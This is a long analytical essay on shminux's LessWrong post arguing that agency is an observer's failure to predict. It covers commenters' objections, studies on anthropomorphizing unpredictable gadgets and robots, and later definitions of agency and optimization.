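# shminux's "Agency is bugs and uncertainty" and the view that agency depends on the observer

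## The post: agency as what an observer cannot predict

Agency, in ordinary speech and in most philosophy, is the capacity to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes a standard theory that ties this capacity to acting intentionally, which means that the being's own desires, beliefs and intentions cause its movements in the right way. Under that theory, agency doesn't depend on an observer, so a castaway alone on an island is as much an agent as anyone else. In June 2015, the pseudonymous writer shminux proposed a different view in a short post, *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*. They guessed that agency is, in many cases, a product of an observer's failure to predict and explain a thing's behavior.

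The post appeared on LessWrong, a community blog and forum about human rationality that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in March 2009, according to the EA Forum. Shminux has commented there for many years and now uses the account name Shmi. The archive at GreaterWrong, an alternative way of browsing the forum, dates the post to 6 June 2015 and shows a modest 20 points and 30 comments. In a note at the top, shminux says that people often discuss the idea in pieces, but reports not having seen anyone summarize it in one place.

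### The argument in steps

The central sentence defines agency as "the capacity to act and make choices" and then calls it a "manifestation of the observer's inability to explain and predict the agent's actions". Most of the rest is illustration. Put in order, the reasoning seems to run like this:

1. An observer can predict and explain some systems well and others badly.
2. When an observer can predict a system in detail, the system strikes that observer as mechanical, and talk of its choices adds little.
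3. When an observer can make no useful prediction at all, the observer tends to explain the behavior by supposing a will behind it.
4. How predictable a system is depends partly on who is predicting, and on what that observer knows.
5. The same system can therefore look like an agent to one observer and a mechanism to another, or pass from one to the other as a single observer learns more.
6. So agency, in many cases, comes from the observer's ignorance and is not something the system has on its own.

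The first five steps are about how things look to people. shminux gives no separate argument for the sixth, which is about what agency is.

### A misbehaving program, seen from two sides

The post takes its title from the example of a computer program that does something unexpected. The user often feels that a hostile intelligence is working against them, so they swear at the machine and occasionally hit it, as they would a real enemy. The programmer who wrote the code sees the same misbehavior as bugs, and debugs the code or documents the fault.

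The "bugs" in the title are faults in the program under observation, and the "uncertainty" is that of the user, who cannot tell why the program is doing what it does. The title can easily be misread as a claim that seeing agency is itself a bug in human perception. One commenter did describe false attributions of agency as bugs of that kind, and shminux replied that this was probably the crux of their disagreement.

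This is the best of the examples, because the program stays the same and only the observer changes. But the two people differ in more than knowledge. The programmer can fix the fault and the user can't, and being helpless in front of a machine might be enough to make someone angry at it whether or not they understand it. shminux also makes a small concession: "Sometimes I personalize especially nasty bugs." That fits the argument if the nasty bugs are the ones whose cause shminux has not yet found. If shminux also curses at bugs they fully understand, frustration would explain some of the personalizing that the argument attributes to ignorance.

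Video games are an example in which a single observer learns over time. Some non-player characters, which the game's software controls, seem stupid at first and others seem smart. The longer someone plays, the better they can predict all of them, and the less "agenty" the characters appear, even though the software has not changed. The player loses the sense of being up against something that might do anything. The passage also shifts from whether a character looks smart to whether it looks like an agent, and commenters discussed that shift.

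### Why dice do not count

If unpredictability alone made things look like agents, a fair die should look more like one than most animals do. To avoid this conclusion, shminux separates randomness from uncertainty. Predicting that something will behave randomly is still a prediction. For example, although nobody can say which face a die will show next, anyone can predict that 600 throws will produce 100 sixes, give or take about nine, and can bet or plan on that basis.

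Shminux means Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. The post uses the term to mean failing to make any useful prediction, even a probabilistic one. The idea had already entered arguments about free will. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) introduced an essay that draws on it, and a reader of his blog asked whether a dog has free will, since it seems to run on instinct but its next move is never certain. On shminux's view, the answer would depend on who is watching the dog. A trainer who has worked with it for years should see less agency in it than a stranger does.

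The post's example is a tornado. Someone who cannot predict where it will go, and who has trouble getting out of its way, may feel that it is coming after them on purpose. Whether a probabilistic model is "useful" depends on what the observer needs it for. A forecaster who knows how often tornadoes strike a county has a good model for setting insurance premiums, but that model is almost useless to a driver who has to choose between two roads in the next minute. The line between randomness and Knightian uncertainty therefore shifts with the observer's purposes as well as their knowledge. The post offers no measure of how bad a prediction must be before agency appears.

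### Patients, oneself, and Omega

A nurse told shminux that nurses learn not to get upset when difficult patients misbehave, and to treat them less as agents and more as algorithms that need debugging. Parents of young children get similar advice.

The nurse's case differs from the others in a way shminux does not mention. The player stops seeing agency in a game character after learning to predict it, but the nurse may have no idea what the patient will do next. She stops thinking of the patient as a responsible agent because this keeps her calm and lets her do her job. If that works, seeing someone as an agent is at least partly under the observer's control and need not depend on prediction. The example supports the view that agency is a way of regarding things much more than the view that ignorance produces it.

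Shminux is less sure about self-knowledge. People who know themselves well enough to predict their own response in some situation may feel that the response is automatic, but shminux adds, "Or maybe not. I am not sure." Shminux expects that, with a capacity for full introspection, they would ascribe much less agency to themselves, probably because the concept would stop being useful. Shminux then wonders whether the same would hold for a superintelligence capable of perfect or near-perfect self-reflection. In this sentence, the only one in the post about superintelligence, shminux asks how such a mind would regard itself and makes no prediction about what it would do.

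The extreme case is Omega, the usual name on LessWrong for the predictor in Newcomb's problem. William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. A player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and another containing $1,000. Before the game starts, the predictor, which is almost never wrong, forecasts the player's choice. It puts $1 million in the closed box if it expects the player to take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise. Some philosophers say the player should take both boxes because the contents are already fixed, while others say to take only the closed one because people who do so almost always get $1 million.

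The dispute hardly matters for the argument about agency. shminux needs only the predictor, to whom, they write, humans are "just automatons without a hint of agency". A perfect predictor would learn nothing from watching people choose, and in *shminux's shortform* they joke that it could skip the boxes and simply pay $1,000 to everyone who would have taken both and $1 million to everyone who would have taken one.

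The usual statement of Newcomb's problem specifies how accurate Omega's predictions are, but not how Omega makes them. If Omega tracks every particle in the player's brain, "automaton" seems a natural enough description of the player. But Omega might instead work out what the player believes and wants, and how the player weighs a sure $1,000 against a likely million. Its near-perfect predictions would then rely on the concept of an agent. Shminux assumes, without saying so, that excellent prediction makes that concept unnecessary.

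### How this differs from the intentional stance

The post may remind some readers of Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Someone playing chess against a computer rarely thinks about its circuits. They ask what an opponent who wanted to win would do, and the answer is often good enough to play by. On Dennett's instrumentalist view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, attributing mental states to a system is appropriate when it helps to predict the system successfully. Most defenders of the standard theory think it is appropriate only if the system has the right internal states.

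A commenter asked whether the post was describing the intentional stance. shminux granted a similarity, but said that something like the stance "is forced on us when we fail to predict a behavior", often subconsciously, which makes it an involuntary action and hardly a stance. The nurse's patients fit this account badly too. The two views seem to differ more than shminux acknowledged. For Dennett, treating something as an agent is justified when it predicts behavior well. In shminux's account, we do it because prediction has failed, and shminux does not claim that it then helps. The driver who concludes that the tornado is hunting them is no better able to predict its path.

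### A claim about people and a claim about agency

The post makes two claims without separating them, though they need different kinds of support. The psychological claim is that people attribute agency to things they cannot predict. The constitutive claim is that being an agent is nothing more than being unpredictable to some observer. Much of the wording fits the psychological claim, as when the user gets "a feeling" of hostility, the tornado "may appear" to give chase, and game characters "appear" less agenty with practice. But the title and the central sentence make the constitutive claim, as does the line about Omega, which shminux states without qualification.

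The psychological claim is plausible, and experimenters could test it by making a device more or less predictable and asking people how much it seems to have a mind of its own. The post offers no such evidence, only recognizable anecdotes. Failed prediction is also unlikely to be the only thing that leads people to see agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 1944 work by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel for the finding that people interpret even the interactions of animated objects in terms of desires, beliefs and intentions. People watching such animations may not have first tried and failed to predict anything.

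Even if the psychological claim about how people detect agency were true without exception, the constitutive claim about what agency is would not follow. People judge the distance of mountains partly by haze, so mountains look closer than they are on a clear day, but distance is not haze. To establish the constitutive claim, shminux also needs the premise that no fact about the system makes an attribution of agency right or wrong. If only the psychological claim is true, the driver fleeing the tornado makes an understandable mistake in treating it as an agent. If the constitutive claim is also true, the tornado is an agent relative to that driver, in the only sense in which anything is an agent.

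In the thread, shminux endorsed the constitutive claim, and their other writing suggests where the missing premise comes from. In a comment on the profile page for Shmi, they argue that people have no direct access to an underlying reality, only to models of it, so that even "exist" is a matter of degree. In an answer about free will in *All of Shmi's Comments + Replies*, they apply this to choice and say there are no objective intentional decisions, "only our perception of them". The resulting view of agency is deflationary, because to call something an agent is only to describe how an observer models it. Readers who share this outlook will find the constitutive claim natural, but the examples in the post give other readers little reason to accept it.

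The hedges complicate this reading. "My guess" marks the whole idea as tentative. "In many cases" fits the psychological claim, since people might attribute agency for several reasons. But if the claim is about what agency is, the phrase implies that some agency does not come from an observer's ignorance, and shminux does not say what that agency would be. The central sentence also refers to "the agent's actions", which assumes there is an agent before explaining what an agent is.

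The closing paragraph, on feelings, deliberate choices, free will, consent and responsibility, has a similar tension. Shminux calls these "useful, if illusory, concepts" for someone who lives among intellectual peers and wants those peers to credit them with at least as much agency as they credit in return. Calling the concepts useful fits a deflationary view well, but calling them illusory fits less well, because an illusion needs some truth that the observer is missing, and on the constitutive claim there is no truth about who really makes choices. Shminux left that question for a different post.

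## How commenters tested the claim, and shminux's replies

Several commenters on *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* recognized the experience it describes, and one or two gave better examples than shminux did. Most of the argument was about whether that experience reveals anything about what agency is.

### Opponents who come to seem like machines

The most detailed supporting story came from a commenter who could beat all their friends at *Super Smash Bros. Brawl*, a Nintendo fighting game. At a local tournament, they met the best player in their state and landed one light hit in two games. After they had practiced with that player for a while, games against their old friends became a chore, because each friend had habits. A friend who was shielding would always roll away when the commenter got behind them, so the commenter only had to wait for the roll and attack. It felt like playing a computer-controlled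 opponent.

The commenter still couldn't reliably beat the stronger player and eventually asked for advice. The stronger player said, "you play like a robot, in a bad way," and pointed out on a replay that the commenter also reacted to certain situations the same way every time.

This is better evidence than the post's own video game example, because the commenter's friends had become mechanical to them, and they were in turn mechanical to someone better. Another commenter reported a similar feeling about GNU Go, a free program that plays the board game Go. They could tell where it was heading when it played with a handicap, but found it much less predictable on even terms.

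Another commenter wondered whether the idea explains why ancient people saw gods in the weather and the sea. They added that it might also explain the "AI effect", in which people stop regarding a program as AI once they understand how it works. Shminux called this a good example, but it concerns intelligence rather than agency. Someone who no longer thinks a chess program is intelligent may still say it is trying to win.

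### Unpredictable things that do not seem like agents

If agency is only an observer's failure to predict, something should seem like an agent to an observer exactly when that observer cannot predict it. Commenters offered counterexamples, both unpredictable things that don't seem like agents and predictable things that do. The table sorts the main examples by how commenters described them.

| | Seems like an agent | Does not seem like an agent |
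|---|---|---|
| **Predictable** | A simulated robot that hunts for food; a player whose good moves an expert can follow | A pendulum; a ball in a bowl |
| **Unpredictable** | People talking at a picnic; AlphaGo in the middle of a game | Dice; coin flips; the weather |

The post had already dealt with dice by counting "it will behave randomly" as a prediction. One commenter tried to make this more exact by asking whether being an agent means having an "uncomputable probability distribution", in the sense that nobody can feasibly build a simulation that gives useful probabilistic predictions. Shminux would not put it that way, and said only that things seem more agenty to people who cannot predict them "with any degree of certainty".

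One commenter raised a harder case, the weather, which did not seem at all agenty to them. shminux replied that forecasters have probabilistic models of the weather good enough for planning a picnic, but no such model will predict the conversation at the picnic beyond topics like the food. This answers the objection for anyone with access to a forecast, but a sailor in 1750 had no reliable forecast and could still have thought of the wind as something without agency.

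Some commenters proposed other features that lead people to see agency. One suggested the feeling of "I don't understand", since people understand coin flips very well but can't predict them. This is compatible with the post, which refers to failing to "explain and predict". Another suggested a mixture of pattern and surprise, where someone's predictions are clearly better than chance but occasionally go badly wrong. That fits dogs and people well, but it conflicts with the post, which places agency where an observer can make no useful prediction at all. A third thought that people also detect goals, by noticing movements that resemble their own searching and exploring. People might then overlook agency in a tree, which this commenter was willing to call an agent, because its actions are so unlike theirs.

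### Predictable things that do

The most direct counterexample came from a commenter who had written a simulation of a robot. In its hunting mode, the robot predictably finds and eats virtual food particles. The commenter was "quite willing to say it has agency", though of a limited sort, despite having written it and knowing exactly how it works. In the post, the programmer sees bugs where the user sees a hostile mind, but this programmer reported seeing an agent. Shminux did not reply, but might have said that the commenter could predict that the robot would reach the food without predicting every turn it would take. That distinction matters for later definitions of agency.

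The same commenter called unpredictability "a complete red herring". They argued that weak players seem robotic because they are predictably wrong. An expert who could follow a player's thinking and approved of the strategy would be unlikely to call that player a robot, even if the moves were easy to predict. The *Brawl* story fits this explanation at least as well as it fits shminux's, since the stronger player said "in a bad way".

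People's predictions of their own behavior raise a related problem. One commenter, citing the philosopher Jenann Ismael, described agency as a self-fulfilling prophecy. On this account, people feel like agents because they think, usually correctly, that they will do whichever of several things they say they will do next. Someone who says "I'll have the soup" is making a very reliable prediction, and making it is part of what makes them feel in charge. Shminux, by contrast, had guessed that people capable of full introspection would ascribe less agency to themselves.

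Another commenter thought that whether people like their own response matters more than whether they can predict it. On this view, people who foresee their response call it mechanical if they dislike it, but take credit for it if they think it's a great idea. Shminux agreed, and added that being unable to change a response limits how well someone can know themselves.

### Partial overlap and identity

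One commenter accepted most of the examples but rejected the conclusion, telling shminux, "you're confusing a partial overlapping with an identity." They said that only some bugs look like agency, and that some behavior looks like agency because it is smart. For example, when they first asked the text editor Emacs to replace "blue" with "red", it also changed "Blue" to "Red" and "BLUE" to "RED", which gave them the same feeling of agency that a bug might have. They thought that people evolved to over-attribute agency to dangerous things because missing a real agent is the worse mistake. In their view, agency involves representing reality, planning toward a goal, and exploring possible solutions in ways that surprise onlookers.

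Shminux objected to the word "misattribute". They replied that agency is relative to the observer and that there is no absolute difference between true and apparent agency. They also thought most of the commenter's definition followed from its last part, because once something surprises us, we assign it the other attributes of an agent.

The reply states shminux's position clearly but does little to support it. The commenter had said that agents surprise people because of what they can do, which makes surprise a consequence of agency. Shminux reversed this, making surprise the source of agency, without saying why that order is better. The reply also does not answer the overlap objection, because many surprising things, such as a burst pipe, never acquire the other attributes.

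Shminux then stated what they saw as the crux: "To a superintelligence, we are CPUs without agency." One commenter joked that LessWrong was discussing theology without realizing it, since the old puzzle is whether people have free will if God knows everything they will decide. Another complained of "too much dissolving of useful concepts". They argued that knowing how humans run does not stop humans from behaving as agents, because a human still takes in energy and uses it to steer events.

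Another commenter asked whether agency remains a good abstraction for someone who knows everything about a complex system. This seems a better question than whether humans are "really" agents, and the answer isn't obviously no. Programmers rarely think of their code as having a humanlike capacity to act, as the commenter pointed out, but they still find the concept of a software agent useful.

### The tornado dispute

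When shminux repeated the post's tornado example in the thread, a commenter answered that a tornado wouldn't follow anyone by chance. If one kept following a person who was trying to evade it, something would have to be steering it, and that would be evidence of purpose.

The reply, apparently from shminux, was a counterexample in which a person's own movements disturb the air and change the tornado's path. Unless the person can deduce this, they will attribute agency to the weather, "whereas the only agentiness here (if any) is your own". The example shows that something can follow a person without meaning to, but it works as a counterexample only if the person is wrong to see the tornado as an agent. On the constitutive claim they are right, because they cannot predict the tornado, so it is an agent relative to them.

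The commenter was not persuaded, and asked what mechanism could produce anything so improbable. They preferred real cases of one thing following another. A bumper sticker follows its car, iron filings a magnet, nearby objects a planet, and a dog its master. The commenter saw purpose only in the dog, and proposed that purpose requires spending energy to accomplish the task. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the center with energy from whatever knocked it away, while the dog has to use its own. The commenter didn't mind that the boundary might be fuzzy, since they thought everything is fuzzy when examined closely enough.

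Nobody answered the energy proposal. It is attractive because it makes no reference to an observer, but it is incomplete. A tornado uses an enormous amount of energy and fails the test only because it doesn't use that energy to follow anyone. Judging that requires already knowing what counts as the tornado's task.

### Agency, intelligence and personhood

Perhaps the most careful criticism came from a commenter who loved the post but thought it "mostly wrong". They mention AlphaGo, the Go program that Google DeepMind announced in January 2016, so they must have written at least seven months after the post. Their main complaint was that shminux switches between the capacity to act and make choices, intelligence, and personhood. They argued that a game player with predictable moves will seem dumb, but still acts and makes choices. Nobody calls a pendulum dumb, because nobody tries to work out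 its beliefs and goals from its swing.

The commenter proposed that even AlphaGo's programmers see it as intelligent while playing against it, and concluded that judgments of intelligence depend on uncertainty about individual moves and on whether those moves succeed. This partly supports shminux's view. The programmers understood AlphaGo's design but could not predict its next move, so if the post is right, we would expect them to see it as intelligent. But the condition about success doesn't support the view, since it is needed only because a program that made baffling moves and lost would look broken.

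The commenter was also glad that moral status does not depend on "an attribution that I can only make in ignorance". They thought that being able to examine or even edit a mind in detail should not make it seem unworthy of moral consideration. This is mostly a reason to hope that the constitutive claim is false. But the post connects agency with consent and responsibility, so a defender of the claim would need to explain why patients don't become less able to consent as their doctors understand them better.

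The same comment explains the nurse's advice better than the post does. Anger makes sense toward something that will respond to it, and a detached, debugging attitude makes sense toward someone whose behavior won't change when others disapprove.

### Experiments on unpredictable gadgets and robots

Shminux had told another commenter that failed prediction forces something like the intentional stance on people, often subconsciously. Psychologists had tested a closely related claim five years before the post. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues studied anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics such as intentions and feelings to nonhuman things, in *Making sense by making sentient* (2010). Waytz describes the studies in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (2013).

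In one study, people who reported that their computers malfunctioned more often also attributed more of a mind to them. This is almost exactly shminux's example of the frustrated user, though the causation could also run the other way, since people who think their computer is out to get them may remember more of its failures. In three further studies, participants attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that operated unpredictably than to predictable ones, and brain scans showed more activity in regions associated with thinking about minds.

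Another study fits shminux's account less well. Participants watched videos of a robot, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to predict what it would do. The paid group anthropomorphized the robot more. Because they were chosen at random, they probably knew no less about the robot than the others did, but they had more reason to predict its behavior. So the observer matters, as shminux said, but what an observer wants can matter as well as what they fail to predict. Other motives also have an effect. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) cites evidence that people attribute more mind to those they like.

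Waytz thinks people see minds in things partly to gain a sense of understanding and control. To test this, participants wrote about animated shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot, describing two of them in human terms and two objectively. They felt better able to understand and predict the two they had described in human terms. This is closer to Dennett's view than to shminux's, although it remains unclear whether participants could actually predict those two better. The result is also a puzzle for shminux, because if seeing a mind in something makes it feel more predictable, the appearance of agency ought to start fading as soon as it arises.

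Some of the other experiments that Waytz reviews do not isolate prediction. Barrett and Johnson (2003) had participants describe marbles moved by an electromagnet. Those who controlled the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, and those who did not control it did so significantly more often. But the participants with the magnet could both control and predict the marbles, just as shminux's programmer can both fix the bug and explain it. Morewedge (2009) found that people playing money games were more likely to think they were facing an intentional agent, rather than a mindless computer, when they lost or got an unfair share. The bad luck of a crash might likewise make someone more likely to see the program as an agent.

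Evidence from robots is consistent with the gadget studies. *Effects of anticipated human-robot interaction and predictability of robot behavior* (Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and Bobinger, 2011) found that people who expected to interact with an unpredictable robot anthropomorphized it more than those who expected a predictable one or no interaction.

In *Do as I say*, Mubin and Bartneck (2015) ran their test with a real robot in the room. Participants gave spoken commands to small LEGO robots in a shooting game, while a hidden operator drove the robots. For half the participants, the robot got 30% of commands wrong, at unpredictable moments. The other half had a robot that either always obeyed or always got one particular command wrong, for instance by turning right whenever they said left.

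Of the 24 participants, 23 supplied usable data. They rated the unpredictable robot as more humanlike, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (F(1,19) = 3.58, p = 0.07). Based on those figures, predictability accounted for about 16% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. That would be a large effect if it held up, but with so few people the true effect could easily be close to zero. Participants were clearly less patient with the unpredictable robot, which fits the example of the swearing user.

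The experiment also provides weak evidence about the idea that predictable players seem robotic only when they are predictably wrong. Whether the robot ended up doing the right thing had no detectable effect on how humanlike or intelligent people thought it was. But with about six people in each condition, Mubin and Bartneck could have missed a sizable difference.

*We Do Not Anthropomorphize a Robot Based Only on Its Cover* (2023), a review drawing on 134 experimental studies, reports that people anthropomorphize a robot more when its conversation is unpredictable than when it follows a recognizable pattern. It also cites a study in which people with more experience of robots anthropomorphized them less, as shminux's remarks about game characters would suggest. But faces, voices and lifelike movement also affect how much people anthropomorphize robots. People anthropomorphized a robot arm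 more when it moved like a human arm, even though they could also better anticipate where it would go, which contradicts the simplest form of the psychological claim.

Shminux's exemption for randomness also looks doubtful. The review's example of unpredictable behavior is a robot that answers questions at random. The exemption might still hold if the participants did not realize the answers were random, but *Seeing Minds in Others* cites evidence that people lean toward intentional explanations even when they suspect the behavior is random.

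These studies all measure something a little different from agency as the post defines it. A rating of how humanlike a robot seems is closer to personhood than to the capacity to act and make choices, so the later commenter's complaint about switching between the two applies here too. The review also distinguishes sincerely believing that a thing has a mind from only talking or acting as if it does. Someone can say that a triangle on a screen "had a great idea" without thinking that triangles have ideas, and most people who swear at a computer would probably deny that it was trying to annoy them.

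## Amoebas, bubbles and definitions of agency that survive prediction

Shminux returned to the idea several times, linking to *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* in comments from 2018 and 2022. Many of the later examples are much simpler than people, such as single cells and bubbles in a pot of boiling water. The bubbles are the most useful example because anyone who thinks a bacterium has a little agency and a bubble has none should be able to name the difference.

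### Passengers who feel like drivers

Shminux's 2018 post *Decisions are not about changing the world* extends the view to choice. Shminux argues that people are automatons who think of themselves as agents, and that making a decision is the experience of learning which of several possible worlds is actual. They compare a person to a passenger who feels like the driver. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, Shminux counts only two possible worlds, one with a winner who takes only the closed box and one with a loser who takes both.

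A commenter protested that people, cats and driverless cars all decide things in the ordinary sense of the word. After a crash, people want to know what the car saw and decided. Shminux replied that there is no "top-down causation" in physics to support the idea that people intentionally steer the world, and that "the more we know, the less agenty the entity feels". The remark about how agenty an entity feels repeats the psychological claim from 2015. The argument about causation is new, and the philosopher Christian List has since offered an answer to it.

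### Amoebas and thermostats

In January 2022, shminux argued in another short post that nobody can understand human agency without understanding an amoeba's agency. They thought the two differ only in degree, and that anyone who disagrees is treating humans as the only real agents, which is close to saying that only humans have souls. Shminux doubted that introspection makes humans easier to study, since there was no evolutionary need for it to be accurate. They wondered why AI researchers didn't start with simple creatures, or even with things that aren't alive.

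One commenter suggested that what people mean by agency may appear only above some threshold of complexity, with amoebas below it, and asked why we wouldn't otherwise talk about the agency of electrons. Shminux welcomed the question and said they would want to start with that threshold, or zone. This is a sensible research suggestion, but it fits badly with the 2015 view, because a threshold of complexity would be a fact about amoebas and people that would not change as an observer learned more about them.

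Another commenter compared the post's claim to saying that nobody can understand digital addition without understanding the clay tokens of Mesopotamian accountants. The tokens do embody addition, but counting things is a quicker way to learn it. Shminux answered that if people had only a mysterious blinking board to look at, going back to the tokens might not be a bad idea. The commenter then made a stronger point, that an amoeba is simpler than a person but may be less simple *as an agent*, just as a plainly written program for addition is easier to follow than the register readouts of a highly optimized one. Shminux agreed there was a trade-off.

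In 2015, shminux told a commenter that there was no absolute difference between true and apparent agency. A later exchange about thermostats shows that they had moved away from this view. A commenter thought that thermostats count as agents on most natural definitions, and that people resist this because they understand how thermostats work. Shminux agreed and linked to the 2015 post, but then contrasted "real" agency with the "mysterious" kind that comes from not understanding some glorified thermostat. The quotation marks around "real" may be ironic, but studying amoebas to learn about agency makes little sense unless there is something in them to find.

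By August 2022, shminux was trying to build up an agent from first principles, while still calling agency a black-box description that is absent from any detailed physical account. The outline starts with a universe that is partly predictable, since otherwise no model of it could work. Some persistent features of that universe turn usable energy into entropy, as stars do. If such a feature also contains what appears to be a miniature model of its surroundings, and spends energy to preserve itself and the model, it is close to being an agent. Shminux admitted that the outline has plenty of holes. The phrase "what appears to be" still implies an observer, but the outline doesn't require that observer to be bad at prediction.

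### Bubbles in boiling water

By contrast, shminux had conjectured in an earlier post that vapor bubbles "maximizing their volume" in boiling water do not differ in kind from bacteria following a sugar gradient to food. They cited that post when discussing a research plan by John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment. Wentworth had asked whether an *E. coli* bacterium is an agent and whether it has a model of the world. Shminux was puzzled that people spent so little time on such basic questions, but also suspected that the questions might have no answer.

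In another thread, shminux compared a bacterium to a bubble. Both bob in all directions, grow and divide, while the bacterium inches toward more sugar and the bubble inches upward. Shminux asked what the internal difference is if the bacterium is an optimizer (a process that brings about a narrow set of outcomes from many starting points) and the bubble is not.

A commenter answered that the bacterium tries out directions, measures the sugar as it goes, and swims differently depending on the result, while the bubble measures nothing. This seems right, and an experimenter could check it by altering the receptors with which the bacterium detects sugar. The bacterium will then go somewhere else, even though the water and the sugar are the same. The bubble has no part like that, so the experimenter could redirect it only by changing its surroundings.

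Another commenter used a stricter definition. They thought that evolution optimizes bacteria, and that an organism is itself an optimizer only if it can learn, so that a change in reward leads to a lasting change in strategy. When shminux asked about sea cucumbers and plants, the commenter conceded that the boundary was hard to place. But both this commenter and the previous one would place it by looking at how the organism works, without needing to know how well anyone can predict it.

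Shminux brought up the bubbles again in July 2022, along with stars and solar flares, in a comment on *A physicist's approach to origins of life* (2022). That post suggests asking whether it is useful to call something alive, instead of whether it "really" is. Its example is a chicken crossing the road. People explain the chicken's steps by where it is trying to go, because a description of its neurons would be much less practical. People also used to explain falling objects by their goals, until Newtonian physics provided a better explanation.

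Shminux commented that agency is probably an "effective description" in the same sense. This view is much closer to Dennett's intentional stance than the 2015 post was, because an effective description is one that works. The physicist replied with some very preliminary results of their own. They had expected people to see agency in things that seem to plan further ahead, but the number of mistakes in the planning mattered more. Shminux thought the finding was worth publishing. It might support the psychological claim, but it provides little evidence about which descriptions are effective.

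### Predicting the win without predicting the moves

An example in *Optimization*, a LessWrong reference page that Eliezer Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, poses the biggest problem for shminux's original view. Someone playing against the chess program Stockfish can predict that it will win much more easily than they can predict its next move. For a ball rolling down a complicated mountain, the next movement is easier to predict than the stopping point. Assuming that the ball is trying to reach the bottom doesn't help, because it may roll into a pit and stay there, so the way to predict where it stops is to follow the slope step by step.

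The 2015 post treats failure to predict as a single condition, but Stockfish's opponent can't predict its moves and can still predict the result, because they think of it as trying to win. The driver fleeing the tornado can predict neither its path nor where it will end up. The distinction between predicting the steps and predicting the result also explains how a commenter in 2015 could see agency in a food-hunting robot they had programmed themselves.

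Writers on LessWrong call this combination "Vingean", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who pointed out that authors cannot work out exactly what a character smarter than themselves would do. Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, titled a 2022 post *Vingean Agency*. Agency in this sense still depends on the observer, because a mind that could calculate every line of play would not need to predict the result from the goal. *Optimization* calls optimization "a viewpoint we take on a process".

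But the page also says it makes sense to regard Stockfish as more of an optimizer than the ball, even though we could in principle know Stockfish in more detail. Shminux's view implies instead that a programmer with a complete record of Stockfish's calculations should see less agency in it than a hiker sees in a bouncing boulder.

The page measures optimization power as log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability of getting a result at least as good without any optimization. A one-in-a-million result scores about 19.9 bits. A bubble's score depends heavily on the baseline. A bubble that reliably rises scores several bits compared with random drift, but zero compared with buoyancy alone, which is the obvious baseline for a bubble. For Stockfish, a natural baseline is random legal moves, which would almost never beat a competent player.

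### Disturbing the bubble and the bacterium

Some definitions don't involve prediction. *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from a broad range of starting states toward a small set of target states, despite disturbances. The system must include both the optimizer and what it optimizes.

The bubble does better on this test than one might expect. It can start almost anywhere in the pot and still reach the surface, and a sideways push only delays it. But it collapses if the water cools by a few degrees, and if someone holds an upside-down bowl in the pot, the bubble rises into it and stays there because it never moves down to get around the rim.

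A bacterium copes with more disturbances, since it can follow the sugar if someone moves it and keeps working over a range of temperatures. Because it keeps trying new directions, it also has some chance of wandering out of a dead end, though a strong enough gradient could hold it there. A mouse would do better still. So shminux seems to be right, at least on this test, that the differences are of degree. But the test measures them by how many starting points and disturbances a system can handle, and learning more about the bacterium doesn't reduce that number. Someone does have to choose which target states to ask about, but they don't decide whether the system reaches them.

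### Ten moves and three models

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a more formal way to compare descriptions. They describe a system either by the function it optimizes or by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and use Bayes' rule to infer which description its behavior supports. A simplified example with made-up numbers shows the observer's role.

Suppose someone watches a system make ten moves and considers three models of it. One, the goal model, predicts moves from the goal the system seems to have.

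| Model | Probability it gave each observed move | Probability of all ten moves |
|---|---|---|
| Goal model | 0.8 | 0.107 |
| Crude mechanical model | 0.5 | 0.00098 |
| Complete mechanical model | 1 | 1 |

An observer who has only the goal model and the crude model, and who starts out undecided, should favor the goal model by about 110 to 1 after seeing the ten moves. An observer who also has the complete model should favor it over the goal model by about 9 to 1 after seeing the same system make the same moves.

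This concedes a good deal to shminux, since the better description depends on what the observer knows, as it did for the user and the programmer in the 2015 post. But the first observer favors the goal model because it predicts well, not because prediction has failed. It predicts equally well for the second observer, who has a better model. The complete model also doesn't show that the system has no goal. If the system is a chess program, the complete model will include the code that scores positions, which is where the goal is.

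The comparison also ignores how much longer the complete model is. Suppose that each extra bit needed to write a model down halves its initial probability. The 9 to 1 lead after ten moves equals only about 3.2 bits, so the complete model is still less probable than the goal model if it is even four bits longer. Each further move adds about 0.32 bits to the lead, so a complete model that is a million bits longer would need about three million moves to catch up. This calculation also leaves out the time needed to run the model, which would be impractically long for a simulation of every atom in a brain.

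Stockfish's opponent can't predict individual moves with anywhere near 80% accuracy, but the same method works on results. Suppose the goal model gives Stockfish a 99% chance of winning each game, and an observer with no idea who is stronger gives it 50%. After ten wins, the odds favor the goal model by more than 900 to 1, although the observer may not have predicted a single move. For the bubble, "it is trying to go up" and "it is lighter than the water" predict the same path, so the odds don't change and the goal adds nothing to the prediction.

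### Is predictability the right test?

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that a system can have free will even if others can predict its behavior. He proposes that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control over its actions. The test is whether the best explanation of its behavior attributes these features to it. List dislikes alcohol and always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants. Friends who know this can predict his order, but he still chooses it. They predict it by thinking about what he wants, and Omega might predict a player's choice of boxes the same way.

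List answers shminux's remark about top-down causation with his account of causal control. When List raises an arm to vote, his intention to vote "yes" makes the difference. The arm would stay down without that intention, and would go up with it in similar circumstances, even if individual neurons fired a little differently. The exact brain state is too specific to make that difference. The intention doesn't have to override physics, because the brain implements it.

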